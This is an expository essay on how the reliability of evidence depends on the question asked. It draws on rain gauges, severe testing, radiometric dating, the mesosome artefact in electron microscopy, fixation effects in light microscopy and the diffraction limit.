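# How the Reliability of Evidence Depends on the Question It Is Used to Answer

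## What it means for a source of evidence to be reliable

An instrument can give right answers to one question and wrong answers to another while working the same way throughout. The reliability of a source of evidence, such as an instrument, test or method of analysis, therefore depends on the question it is used to answer, although people often describe reliability as a fixed property, like weight. A rain gauge illustrates this.

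Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, discuss a weather station's log book entry of "35", meaning 35 mm of water in the rain gauge. Wind makes the gauge collect less rain than fell. A meteorologist who corrects for wind might arrive at 41 mm, and even that could be slightly too high, because the correction relies on idealised assumptions. The entry is a poor measurement of rainfall, about 15% below the corrected value, but it is enough to establish that more than 10 mm fell, because the gauge reads too low and still shows 35. An overestimate can likewise support an upper limit. If the true figure is somewhat below 41 mm, the corrected value is good evidence that no more than 100 mm fell.

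Reliability also depends on how much error the user can tolerate. Suppose the meteorologist adds up a year of weekly readings and gets within 8% of the true total. That is accurate enough for someone who needs the annual rainfall to within 10%, but not for someone who needs it to within 5%. With good wind records and an equation relating wind speed to gauge loss, however, the same log book might yield a total within 5%. Bokulich and Parker hold that people should judge data by their adequacy for a purpose, and on that view, adequacy depends partly on what other resources are available.

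Wind is interference when the goal is to measure rainfall. But a meteorologist who already has an accurate rainfall figure from elsewhere can solve the same equation for the average wind speed during the rain. Similarly, the Curiosity rover carries accelerometers and gyroscopes to keep it upright on steep ground, but the geoscientist Kevin Lewis and colleagues reprocessed the instruments' readings to estimate how gravity changed as the rover climbed Mount Sharp on Mars. They inferred that the rock underneath was too light ever to have lain under 5 km of sediment. This kind of reuse has limits. Rain gauge readings carry no information about the mass of a distant asteroid, because the asteroid did not affect them.

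### Accuracy, precision and resolution

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains the standard international vocabulary of measurement. Its entry *measurement accuracy* defines accuracy as how closely a measured value agrees with the true value. JCGM's *measurement precision* defines precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects, made under specified conditions, agree with each other. People usually express precision as a standard deviation, a measure of scatter. JCGM's *resolution* defines the term as the smallest change in a quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading.

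Bokulich and Parker use a dartboard to explain accuracy, precision and resolution. Accuracy is how close a dart lands to the bullseye, precision is how tightly the darts cluster, and resolution is how thin the dart's point is. Darts can cluster tightly but far from the bullseye. Similarly, a rain gauge at a site with a steady wind would undermeasure rainfall by nearly the same amount in every similar storm.

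Averaging repeated measurements reduces the effect of random error, but not of systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction. JCGM's *measurement trueness* defines trueness, one aspect of accuracy, as how closely the average of infinitely many repeated measurements would agree with a reference value. Systematic error therefore reduces trueness, while random error does not affect it.

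Coarse time resolution can bias an answer as well as blur it. Bokulich and Parker describe how Shaun Marcott and colleagues combined temperature records from 73 sites, drawn from fossils, sediments and ice cores, to reconstruct global temperature over the past 11,300 years and find out how unusual recent warmth is. Such records smooth out short swings, so past warm spells partly disappear and the present looks more unusual than it is. In the standard reconstruction, recent temperatures were warmer than about 82% of the period. Marcott and colleagues then ran their method on synthetic data containing rapid swings, estimated how much variation it missed, and revised the figure to about 72%. The smoothing would matter much less to someone interested only in the slow trend over thousands of years.

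### Data and phenomena

Instruments usually don't directly record what a scientist wants to know. In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguished between data, the records that a method produces, and phenomena, the features of the world that scientists infer from those records. Their simplest example is the melting point of lead. A standard procedure is to put powdered lead in a thin capillary tube, fix a temperature sensor to the outside, and write down the reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor is never at exactly the same temperature as the lead, and nobody spots the exact moment of melting, so the readings vary slightly.

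Those scattered readings are the data. To get from them to the melting point, the experimenter has to assume that the causes of the scatter act independently, are roughly equal in size, push upward as often as downward, and add together. If so, the readings will follow a roughly normal distribution, and their mean will be a good estimate, provided there is no systematic error. The experimenter might then report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C, though no single reading has to equal 327.5.

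When people ask whether data are reliable, they are mostly asking whether they can soundly infer a phenomenon from the data. A log book with no copying errors can still mislead. Woodward (1989) argued in *Data and Phenomena* that an investigator can make this inference soundly without a correct theory of the instrument. His example is the bubble chamber, a vessel of superheated liquid in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. Physicists used it from the mid-1950s. Its inventor, Donald Glaser, and others first thought that electrostatic repulsion formed the bubbles, and the correct explanation, heat from the passing particle, came only in 1958. In the meantime, physicists got good evidence about particles from the chamber.

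The bubble chamber was also no use for finding some particles that would have left evidence in it. In 1983, physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, searched for the W and Z particles, which are extremely rare. A bubble chamber records whatever passes through it, so finding one of these particles would have meant picking out a single photograph from many millions. The physicists used electronic detectors instead.

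### The four parts of a question

A question has four parts that can affect how reliable a source is for answering it: the quantity or claim at issue, the alternatives the evidence has to tell apart, the error the user can tolerate, and the conditions under which the question comes up. "How much did it rain?" specifies only the quantity. "Did more than 10 mm fall at this site last week, or less, given the winds there?" also specifies the alternatives and the conditions, so it comes closer to a question one could check a gauge against.

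Measurement specialists already decide how much uncertainty to tolerate based on what they intend to do with the results. The JCGM calls this upper limit the *target measurement uncertainty*.

The relevant alternatives, meaning the possibilities that a method must be able to tell apart to answer a given question, are easier to overlook. Philosophers have studied them mainly through a case from Dretske's *Epistemic operators* (1970), which Vogel quotes at length. A parent at the zoo tells a child that the striped animals in the pen are zebras. The parent knows what zebras look like, and the pen has a sign, but a mule cleverly disguised by the zoo would look the same. Dretske used the case in an argument about whether knowing something means knowing everything it implies, but it also illustrates a limit of visual evidence, since a glance is enough to distinguish a zebra from the other animals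 likely to be in a zoo but not from a disguised mule. According to Stine (1976), the disguised mule is not a relevant hypothesis in an honest zoo under normal circumstances, so the visitor need not rule it out.

Conditions can change which alternatives are relevant. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, Goldman (1976) imagined a driver, Henry, who looks at a barn from the road. Ordinarily, most people would say that Henry knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that the district is full of papier-mâché facades that travellers always mistake for barns. Henry happens to be looking at a real barn, and his eyesight and view are unchanged. But if he identifies barns by how they look from the road, he will now be wrong much of the time.

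The painted mule problem also arises in laboratories. In the 1920s, groups in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed about whether elements such as carbon give off protons when bombarded with alpha particles. Both groups relied on observers who watched a screen through a microscope for tiny flashes. Bogen and Woodward recount that the Cambridge group tested the observers and found that even trained ones could not reliably tell a proton's flash from an alpha particle's. Seeing a flash was some evidence that a charged particle had arrived, but very weak evidence about which kind.

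Woodward's main case, the detection of weak neutral currents in 1973, shows how hard it can be to exclude every relevant alternative at once. These currents are a form of the weak nuclear interaction, and in a bubble chamber they leave a short shower of tracks without the long straight track of a muon, a heavier relative of the electron. CERN had about 290,000 photographs, about 100 of which showed this pattern, but stray neutrons from the surrounding equipment could produce it too. The physicists could not calculate the number of neutrons exactly, but they only needed to show that neutrons could not account for all the candidates. Rough upper limits from several methods helped show this. The positions of the events also helped, because neutrons should have struck mostly near the walls, while the candidates were spread fairly evenly through most of the chamber.

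A rival American group at the National Accelerator Laboratory worried instead that muons were escaping at wide angles, making ordinary events look muonless. To catch more of them, it moved its rear detector closer and replaced four feet of iron shielding with 13 inches of steel. The neutral currents seemed to vanish, and many in the group concluded that they did not exist. But other particles were now getting through the thinner shield and registering as muons. The change had made the apparatus better at ruling out escaped muons but worse at ruling out other particles mistaken for muons.

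### Reliability and severity

A method's reliability for a given question is how often its data lead to the right answer, across the cases in which people ask that question. It equals the average chance of a right answer across the kinds of case, with each kind weighted by its share of all cases.

Suppose a gauge loses 4% of the rain in calm weeks and 15% in windy ones, and a farmer wants each week's rainfall to within 10%. The gauge gives a good enough answer in every calm week and in no windy week. In a sheltered valley where nine weeks in ten are calm, its reliability for the farmer's question is 90%. On a ridge where four weeks in ten are calm, it is 40%. For a neighbour who can accept an error of 20%, it is 100% in both places. (Philosophers dispute whether such figures are purely empirical, since somebody has to decide which cases count.)

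Reliability measured as an average can hide a serious fault. If a detector is permanently stuck on "absent" and 10 of 1,000 samples contain the substance, the detector is right 990 times. Its reliability for "is the substance present?" is 99%, yet no individual "absent" is evidence of anything. The average leaves out a requirement that Mayo (2000), in *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence*, calls severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data fit the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. The stuck detector's readings always fit the claim that the substance is absent, but they would have fit it just as well had the substance been present.

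Mayo applies this to Heinrich Hertz's attempt to find out whether cathode rays, which stream from the negative electrode in a tube of thin gas, carry an electric charge. The needle of his electrometer stayed still when the rays were on, and Hertz took this as good evidence that they were neutral. Fourteen years later J. J. Thomson argued that Hertz had left enough gas in the tube to hide the effect of a charge. Thomson removed more of the gas and got the deflection that Hertz had missed. In Hertz's tube, the needle would have stayed still whether the rays were neutral or charged.

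A positive result can fail in the same way. In the late 1960s Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts. He had sensibly guarded against local disturbances by using two detectors far apart, because a wave from space should register on both at once. His critics objected that he had chosen which patterns would count as a signal after looking at the data. Anyone who searches noise long enough will find something striking, so the procedure was likely to yield a detection whether or not there were any waves. Other researchers looked for the effect and did not find it.

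Severity also explains why a single rain gauge reading can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another. A reading of 35 mm severely tests the claim that more than 10 mm fell, because wind only removes water, so the gauge would almost certainly not have held 35 mm if 10 mm or less had fallen. The same reading fits the claim that less than 40 mm fell but doesn't test it severely, because 41 mm of rain on a windy day would also have left 35 mm in the gauge.

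### Two wrong dates and a right comparison

In the rain gauge example, the error is small compared with the answer the user needs. Bokulich and Parker give another example in which the error is enormous but still does no harm. A scientist wants to test whether an asteroid impact caused the extinction of the non-avian dinosaurs, and first checks whether the two events coincided. She estimates their ages with radiometric dating, which uses the decay of radioactive atoms in a sample. A systematic bias in the method could make both ages wrong by several million years.

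Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Say that both events happened 66.00 million years ago, that the method adds 4.00 million years to every age, and that its random errors have a standard deviation of 0.04 million years. Each result is then the true age, plus the shared error, plus a random error of its own:

- Impact: 66.00 + 4.00 + 0.03 = 70.03 million years
- Extinction: 66.00 + 4.00 − 0.02 = 69.98 million years

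Both dates are badly wrong, but subtracting one from the other cancels the 4.00 million years of error they share and leaves a gap of 0.05 million years. Random errors in the two dates give their difference a standard deviation of √2 × 0.04, or about 0.06 million years, so a gap of 0.05 is about what one would expect from random error alone. If the events had been half a million years apart, the dates would very probably have differed by far more than this, so the claim that they coincided to within half a million years has passed a severe test. The dates do not severely test the claim that the events coincided to within ten thousand years, because random error would hide a gap that small.

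The same dates give the wrong answer to other questions, such as whether the impact happened more than 68 million years ago. Both dates imply that it happened about 70 million years ago, and repeating the measurements a thousand times would make the estimate more consistent without correcting the error.

A more accurate date can even make the comparison worse. Suppose the scientist redates the extinction with a method that is off by only half a million years, and gets 66.50 million years ago. If she compares that with the old date for the impact, she finds a gap of about 3.5 million years between two events that happened at the same time. Her original comparison worked because both dates were off by the same amount, and now they are off by different amounts.

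The kind of error the dates share also matters. Bokulich and Parker mention a wrong value for the decay constant, the rate at which the atoms decay, as a possible source of bias. A wrong value multiplies each age by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. A factor of about 1.06 would turn 66 million years into 70 million. Equal ages stay equal, so we can still test whether two events coincided, but a true gap of 500,000 years would come out as about 530,000.

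Experimenters deliberately make use of shared errors. Woodward describes a 1928 experiment that looked for a directional asymmetry in how electrons from a radium source scattered. The experimenters could not eliminate the stray electrons that X-rays from the radium knocked out of the apparatus, so they compared counts at two settings between which they saw no reason for the number of stray electrons to differ. They did not need to know that number, as long as it was the same at both settings. If it had differed, the comparison could have shown an asymmetry that was not there.

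The dating method has a precision of 0.04 million years and an error of 4 million years. A geologist who knew only one of those figures would trust the method for unsuitable questions or reject it for suitable ones. JCGM's vocabulary states that accuracy "is not a quantity", and an annotation adds that there is no established way to give it a numerical value. Precision can be given a number, but only for specified conditions, and resolution may vary with noise and with the size of the thing measured. A draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), redefines accuracy more broadly in terms of reference values, of which the true value is one kind. This definition still does not specify which comparison a user wants to make or which errors would spoil it. The problem is whether a single figure for accuracy or precision can describe a method for every use, or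 whether it means little until somebody specifies the question.

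## Electron microscopy: structures in the cell and structures made by the preparation

Electron microscopes have far finer resolution than ordinary light microscopes, but for most of their history the specimen was a dead, dry slice of a cell stained with heavy metals. A micrograph, the picture the microscope produces, can be a sharp and accurate image of the slice and still mislead people about the living cell.

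### What happens to a cell before imaging

Electrons travel down the microscope in a vacuum, where liquid water would evaporate immediately. Microscopists therefore spent the first 50 years of the technique removing all the water from their specimens, as Dubochet recounted in *Life, Liquids and Cryo-Electron Microscopy* (1987). Electrons also get through only very thin specimens, and the light atoms in living matter barely scatter them, so an untreated cell shows little contrast. The standard preparation deals with these problems in five steps:

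1. Fixing. The microscopist soaks the cells in chemicals that hold their molecules in place. Glutaraldehyde links proteins to each other, and osmium tetroxide reacts mainly with the fats in membranes. Large structures stay roughly where they were, but the cell dies and its membranes may bend or break.
2. Drying. Alcohol or acetone replaces the water, in increasing strengths. The overall shape survives fairly well, but the cell shrinks and the solvent washes out some of the fats.
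3. Embedding. Liquid resin soaks into the cell and hardens. It holds the parts in position for cutting, though it can shrink a little as it sets.
4. Slicing. A glass or diamond knife cuts sections about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick. Each section keeps the layout in one plane and loses the depth, so a tube cut across looks like a ring.
5. Staining. Salts of heavy metals such as uranium and lead stick to some parts of the cell more than others. The dark areas in the micrograph show where the metal went, which is only a rough guide to how much material was there.

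Fixing can preserve one property of a structure while changing another. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* (2021), a study of membranes inside cells, cites an experiment on endosomes, small compartments that sort material entering a cell. Aldehyde fixation notably reduced their volume but left the length of their outer membrane unchanged. A researcher could therefore use those micrographs to measure the membrane's length accurately, but not the endosomes' volume. The shrinkage also suggests how fixing could create false structures, because a membrane that stays the same length while enclosing less space has to fold. The same study repeatedly found convoluted membranes in chemically fixed cells but never in cells frozen under high pressure.

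The effects also differ between parts of one cell. *Multimodal interference-based imaging of nanoscale structure and macromolecular motion* (2019) used light to compare human cells before and after ten minutes in paraformaldehyde, a common fixative. Fixation removed about 98% of the measured molecular motion in the nucleus. A measure of fine structure rose by about a third in the cytoplasm, the material outside the nucleus, but its average in the nucleus did not detectably change. With only seven measurements of each, a small change in the nucleus could have been missed.

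From the early 1960s microscopists could use freeze-fracturing, an alternative that needed no chemicals. They froze the cells, cracked them open in a vacuum, coated the broken surface with metal at an angle, and imaged the metal replica. The method's inventors found that frozen yeast could keep growing after it thawed, so at least some of their replicas were of cells that had still been alive.

### The mesosome

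In thin sections of certain bacteria, microscopists saw a pouch or tangle of membrane that seemed to grow inward from the cell's surface. It was best known in Gram-positive bacteria, which have a thick wall and a single membrane. *Molecular Cytology of ‘Little Animals’* (Nanninga, 2023), a memoir by one of the microscopists involved, traces its names. Chapman and Hillier described "peripheral bodies" in 1953. Fitz-James found one in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and in 1960 called it a mesosome. Woutera van Iterson, who headed the Amsterdam laboratory where Nanninga worked, preferred "chondrioid" because she thought it was the bacterial equivalent of a mitochondrion, the structure that supplies energy in animal and plant cells.

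The micrographs also showed mesosomes touching the nucleoid, the region that holds a bacterium's DNA. This interested geneticists because François Jacob and colleagues had proposed in 1963 that a bacterium separates its two copies of DNA by attaching both to the membrane and growing new membrane between them. Antoinette Ryter cut *Bacillus subtilis* into consecutive slices and arrived at a model in which the mesosome attached the DNA to the membrane and divided in two to carry the copies apart.

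Freeze-fracturing at first seemed to confirm this. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching*, described the inner and outer surfaces of the mesosome's envelope and how they differed from the cell membrane. But Nanninga later concluded that frozen cells showed mesosomes only if he had first soaked them in osmium tetroxide. *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, the recollections of a colleague in the same laboratory, also reports that replicas of unfixed cells showed no sign of mesosomes.

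This experiment changed only one step, so it was good evidence that the fixative caused the difference. It did not show which image was accurate, because osmium tetroxide might create mesosomes, or it might protect real ones that freezing would otherwise destroy or hide.

That second possibility was serious, because the nucleoid was also hard to see in the unfixed cells, and bacteria certainly have DNA. In *Preservation of the Ultrastructure of Bacillus subtilis by Chemical Fixation* (1969), Nanninga reported that every step of the chemical procedure produced strong contrast between the nucleoid and the rest of the cell. The DNA appeared as delicate fibrils or thick clumps, depending on the quality of the fixation. Leaving out the fixative therefore made two features fade, one of which was real. Treating every feature that disappears without fixation as an artifact would have meant wrongly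 rejecting the nucleoid.

Distinguishing the two cases required other evidence. Geneticists and biochemists had plenty of independent evidence for bacterial DNA, while nobody had found a clear function for the mesosome. The mesosome's structure also varied with how microscopists fixed the cells, an effect that Silva and colleagues studied at length in 1976. The thawed yeast gave some reason to think that freezing did not cause widespread damage to membranes.

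Nanninga recalls that conference audiences reacted with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He ended his 1971 paper by advising only that "some care is needed" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes from chemically fixed cells, which he now says understated his opinion. By 1981 Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy could title a paper *Bacterial Mesosomes: Method Dependent Artifacts*. An artefact in this sense is a feature of the data that the method or preparation produces and people mistake for a feature of the thing studied. According to Hudson's *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003), microbiologists retracted the discovery in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

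### The dispute over what decided it

Philosophers later used the episode to test whether scientists tell real structures from artefacts by robustness, meaning agreement between different techniques. In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued that they do not. As *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his argument, microscopists spent 15 years treating micrographs from various preparations as evidence for mesosomes, and then decided that mesosomes were an artefact. If agreement between techniques were a good guide, it should not have misled them for so long.

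Sylvia Culp, who wrote that reply, argued that Rasmussen had read too little of the research literature. Culp maintained that, on a fuller reading, the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists used robustness and were right to do so. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejected Culp's account as well and doubted that robustness has much value as evidence. Hudson thought microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", in which they worked out which experimental process they could rely on and then accepted its results.

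Rasmussen's objection defeats robustness if robustness means counting the techniques that agree. Many of the preparations that showed mesosomes used chemical fixation, and techniques that share a step can all be wrong for the same reason. Culp's position is still defensible if agreement counts only between techniques that are unlikely to share an error. But judging that requires knowing where the errors come from, which is much of what Hudson asks for.

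Hudson's account also has a gap. Microbiologists could not call freezing reliable because it showed no mesosomes, since whether cells contain mesosomes was the question. They needed independent evidence, such as that from the yeast. Even then, "reliable" was too broad, as the nucleoid shows, because unfixed freeze-fracturing was good for detecting folded membranes but poor for locating the edge of the DNA.

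The retraction also does not cover every inward fold in every bacterium. For *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans* (2026), Afonso, Botting and colleagues froze cells of this water-dwelling bacterium in liquid ethane without chemical fixing and built three-dimensional images from views at many angles. In 56 such images, they found curved folds of the inner membrane, mostly near the ends of the cell, in about 35% of the cells they examined.

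They argue that the folds are real because chemical fixing cannot have caused them, and because the folds looked alike across two strains and several independent cultures. The first reason is good. The second is weaker because every sample went through the same steps, including a transfer from a growth plate into salt solution, and an artifact of one of those steps would appear as consistently as a real structure. Similar folds in another bacterium, *Geobacter sulfurreducens*, are better evidence, and researchers have linked those folds to higher metabolic activity when iron is scarce. None of this shows that the mesosomes once reported in *Bacillus subtilis* were real, since that is a different bacterium with a different envelope.

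### Hacking's grids

Ian Hacking makes the best-known philosophical case for trusting microscopes in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. Microscopists mount specimens on tiny metal grids with a letter in each square. Manufacturers draw the grid large, in pen and ink, shrink it photographically, and deposit metal on the result. Almost any kind of microscope shows the letters as they were drawn. Anyone who denied that the tiny lettered grid was real would have to believe that the manufacturing went wrong and that a dozen unrelated physical processes all happened to hide the failure.

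Hacking then applies the same reasoning to something nobody made. Low-powered electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, expected to prove that they were artefacts of the electron microscope. He mounted slices of platelets on lettered grids, took electron micrographs, and then imaged the same squares by fluorescence, in which a dye absorbs light and emits it at another wavelength. The dots were in the same places in both sets of images, and Skaer knew within five minutes that he had been wrong. Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for two such different processes to produce the same false pattern repeatedly.

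This is a strong argument about the microscope but a much weaker one about the preparation. A metal grid contains no water and has no membranes to fold, so it would not show the damage that preparation can do to a bacterium. The two images of dense bodies came from the same slices, so anything that had happened to the platelets before slicing would have appeared in both. Agreement between two methods can rule out only errors introduced after the steps they share. If Skaer's slices had contained mesosomes and a dye had made them glow, the electron and fluorescence images would have matched there too, because the membranes would have been in the slice even though they had not been in the living cell.

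Skaer was on fairly safe ground, because dense bodies show up in the electron microscope without any staining or other preparation. Hacking also does not rest everything on coincidence. He says that agreement is "not conclusive reason", warns that stained cells can contain structures that the preparation made, and gives weight to biochemistry and to physical interference, such as watching a glass needle inject fluid into a chosen part of a cell. Only some of these checks concern what the cell was like before anyone prepared it. (Whether agreement between instruments is a general ground for trust is a larger question, which a later section takes up.)

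### What the same micrographs answered well

After microscopists rejected the mesosome, they still accepted other findings from two decades of bacterial micrographs. One of their original questions was whether bacteria, like animal and plant cells, keep their DNA inside a nuclear membrane. The micrographs showed that they do not. This was good evidence because the same kind of preparation readily shows the nuclear membrane in animal cells, so it would very probably have shown one in bacteria if they had one.

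Thin sections also showed that *Bacillus subtilis* has a thick wall and *Escherichia coli* has a layered envelope. Fixing the cells might alter the width of a layer, but a modest change would not make one kind of envelope look like the other.

Nanninga and his colleague Conrad Woldringh later used electron micrographs of osmium-fixed cells to measure lengths across whole populations of *E. coli* and work out when in its growth cycle a cell separates its DNA. If fixing shortens every cell by the same proportion, their order by length stays the same, just as a wrong decay constant leaves the order of two dates unchanged. The measurements would be misleading if dividing cells shrank more than the others.

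### Droplets that appear when the cell dies

Light microscopists also fix cells with related chemicals. Since the 2010s, many have studied condensates, droplets in which certain proteins gather without a surrounding membrane. Proteins continually move in and out of these droplets and can be difficult to follow in a living cell, so researchers often fix the cell and look for bright spots, assuming that the fixative preserves the proteins' arrangement at that moment.

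Irgen-Gioro, Yoshida and colleagues tested that assumption in *Fixation can change the appearance of phase separation in living cells* (2022). They photographed the same human cells alive and again after ten minutes in 4% paraformaldehyde. Most of the cells were making large amounts of a droplet-forming protein, or of the unstructured part of one, joined to a fluorescent tag. For each cell they compared the number of spots, how uneven the light was across the nucleus, and the share of the protein inside spots.

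| Protein | Tag | Cells | Spots after fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of EWS | EGFP | 34 | Increased |
| Part of FUS | EGFP | 17 | Increased |
| Part of TAF15 | EGFP | 24 | Increased |
| Part of TAF15 | DsRed2 | 23 | Increased, with many tiny new ones |
| Part of TAF15 | Halo | 10 | Shrank, dimmed or vanished |
| Whole FUS | EGFP | 21 | No significant change |
| Part of TAF15 joined to FTH1 | Halo | 16 | No significant change |
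| EWS::FLI1, at its natural level | Halo | 15 | No significant change |

In one cell, the EWS fragment was spread evenly through the nucleus before fixing and gathered into many distinct spots afterwards. The TAF15 results also suggest that a standard correction would be hard to apply, because fixing changed the same piece of protein in opposite directions depending on its tag.

To explain this, Irgen-Gioro and colleagues modelled fixing as a race. The protein moves in and out of droplets while the fixative locks it in place, perhaps at different speeds inside and outside. If the movement is much faster than the fixing, the model reduces to a short formula. Let *p* be the share of the protein in droplets in the living cell, and *r* the rate of fixing inside droplets divided by the rate outside. The share in droplets after fixing is then

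*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose 20% of the protein is in droplets. If fixation is twice as fast inside the droplets as outside, 33% of the protein will be in droplets in the fixed cell, because molecules that enter get stuck while those outside can still move. If fixation is twice as fast outside, the figure will be 11%. If the rates are equal, it will be the correct 20%.

Slower movement makes the error smaller. If fixing is twice as fast inside and the combined rate of entering and leaving equals the slower of the two fixing rates, the full model gives 25% instead of 33%. If movement is ten times slower still, it gives about 21%, because most molecules are fixed where they already were.

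The group tested this prediction on two versions of TAF15. Fixing had disrupted the droplets of one, and its molecules stayed in a droplet for about 10 seconds on average. Fixing had not changed the droplets of the other, which was joined to FTH1, and its molecules stayed for about 64 seconds. Fixing took one to two minutes in both cases. The result fits the model, but it comes from one pair of proteins, and the group did not separately measure how fast fixing went inside and outside the droplets. In the model, if *p* is zero, it stays zero, so the model can explain the cell whose spots appeared where none had been visible only if that cell already had clusters too small or faint to detect.

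Fixation can also change where a protein appears in the cell. Fischer, Pervetica and colleagues (2026), in *Overexpressed Spindlin1 relocalizes to the nucleoli during fixation*, studied Spindlin1, a protein that different laboratories had reported in different parts of the nucleus. In living cells, the tagged protein was about as concentrated in the nucleoli, dense regions within the nucleus, as in the rest of the nucleus. After 15 minutes of fixation in 4% formaldehyde at room temperature, it was about twice as concentrated in the nucleoli as in the rest of the nucleus. Cutting off the cells' energy supply did not prevent the shift, which suggests that it was a chemical effect rather than a response by dying cells.

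A fixed cell could therefore show correctly that Spindlin1 was in the nucleus but mislead researchers about where in the nucleus it was. For a shortened form of the protein, fixed cells were misleading even about the broader location, because this form was spread across the nucleus and cytoplasm in living cells but looked concentrated in the nucleus after fixing.

Four months later, Ceconello, Han and colleagues (2026) published *Effects of Chemical Fixation on Stimulated Raman Scattering Microscopy*, which compared living human cells with cells treated with five common fixatives. They used a technique that detects fats and proteins by how their chemical bonds vibrate. The two formaldehyde-based fixatives nonetheless disturbed the signals and their layout least, while the alcohols caused more prominent changes. This doesn't contradict Fischer and colleagues, because one kind of protein can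 move a few thousandths of a millimetre without much changing the total amount of protein in the cell.

### Artefact for one question, result for another

In 2021, the philosopher Carl Craver and the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen proposed a definition of artefacts, after Dan-Cohen had watched two biologists spend months trying to persuade reviewers that their main finding wasn't one. *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, published by Washington University in St. Louis, where both of them work, describes the definition. Its causal part is that some deviant process disrupts the normal connection between what researchers observe and what they want to learn about. Its pragmatic part is that what they want to learn determines which connection counts as normal. Kidney stones, for example, produce sparkles on an ultrasound scan. The sparkles are an artefact to an anatomist, because nothing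 in the kidney looks like that, but they are useful evidence to someone looking for stones, because something is scattering the sound in a distinctive way.

Feest (2022), in *Data quality, experimental artifacts, and the reactivity of the psychological subject matter*, attributes experimental artefacts to faults in the experimenters' reasoning. When experimenters draw a conclusion from data, they rely on the background assumptions that they manipulated and measured what they meant to and that nothing else interfered. An artefact arises when one of these assumptions is false and they don't realise it, so the data don't serve their intended purpose. Microscopists who inferred from their micrographs that bacteria contain mesosomes had wrongly assumed that the preparation had not made the structure they saw.

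Feest believes that this captures both parts of Craver and Dan-Cohen's account, and the two accounts agree about the historical mesosome. They differ once everyone knows about the fault. Suppose a microscopist today sees a mesosome in a fixed *Bacillus subtilis*, recognises it as a product of fixation and ignores it. On Feest's account there is no artefact, because she has made no false assumption. There is still an artefact on Craver and Dan-Cohen's account, because the fixative has disrupted the connection between the micrograph and the cell's anatomy.

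Working microscopists talk in the second way. *The Stack*, a 2013 paper on a newly found bacterial structure, lists mesosomes among the most common artefacts, long after specialists had stopped mistaking them for real structures. But Feest's account better explains why artefacts do harm, and it gives experimenters something definite to check. It also covers cases where the image is accurate, such as when someone draws conclusions about ordinary cells from cells forced to make far too much of a protein.

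In both accounts, the same feature can be an artefact for one question and a result for another, and the mesosome has since become an example. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* (2022) describes *Bacillus subtilis* grown for 12 hours with or without diaphorin, a toxin made by bacteria that live inside an insect. Mesosome-like structures were frequent in the treated cells and inconspicuous in the untreated ones. The paper acknowledges that chemical fixatives cause such structures, but interprets the difference as a sign that diaphorin had altered the cell membrane.

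That inference holds even if living bacteria have no mesosomes, as long as the fixative acts in the same way on both groups. Similarly, the comparison of the impact and extinction dates was sound as long as both dates shared the same error. A more lifelike preparation would not necessarily have been more useful to the researchers. If the toxin weakens the membrane so that it folds only when a fixative disturbs it, rapid freezing would show both groups more accurately but might reveal no difference between them.

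## Light microscopy: locating a molecule and telling two apart

Light microscopes can image living cells and, with fluorescent labels, detect single molecules. But they blur the image over distances far larger than a protein, even when preparation has not altered the cell. A microscopist may be able to locate a molecule to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) from one blurred spot and still have almost no idea whether the spot comes from one molecule or two.

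### The blur

Light spreads out as it passes through a lens, so a single point of light produces a small round spot in the image, called the point spread function. Its width depends on the wavelength of the light and on the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The diffraction limit is the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture. For green light of 520 nm and a good lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4, it is 520/2.8, or about 186 nm. The spot from one molecule is then roughly bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of about 78 nm, while many proteins are only about 5 nm across.

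The diffraction limit came from asking when fine details can be told apart, though people often treat it as the smallest thing a microscope can show. *Answering some questions about structured illumination microscopy* (2022) recounts that Ernst Abbe studied how closely spaced the lines of a regular grating could be before the stripes disappeared from its image. Lord Rayleigh's similar criterion, about 227 nm for this lens, comes from asking how close two stars can appear and still look distinct. *Beyond Rayleigh's criterion* (2006) objects that Rayleigh's rule ignores how many photons, or particles of light, the instrument detects.

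### One spot, two quantities

Each photon from a molecule lands at a random place within the spot. If the microscope collects 1,000 photons with no background light, their average position estimates the spot's centre with a standard error of 78/√1000, or about 2.5 nm. Averaging reduces the random error, as it did with the thermometer readings for the melting point of lead.

Fisher information measures how much data can be expected to reveal about an unknown quantity. The information is higher when a slight change in the quantity would change the pattern of photons more, relative to their random scatter. Formally, if *f* is the probability density for where a photon lands, the information from one photon is the average squared rate at which ln *f* changes with the quantity, and the information from independent photons adds up. The standard error of any unbiased estimate (one that is right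 on average) is at least one divided by the square root of the total information.

For the position of a bell-shaped spot with standard deviation σ, each photon contributes 1/σ² to the Fisher information, so *N* photons give a minimum error of σ/√*N*. This is the same 2.5 nm that simple averaging achieves. *Passive optical superresolution at the quantum limit* (Lvovsky, Grace and colleagues, 2026) shows that no other measurement of the light could locate a single source more precisely.

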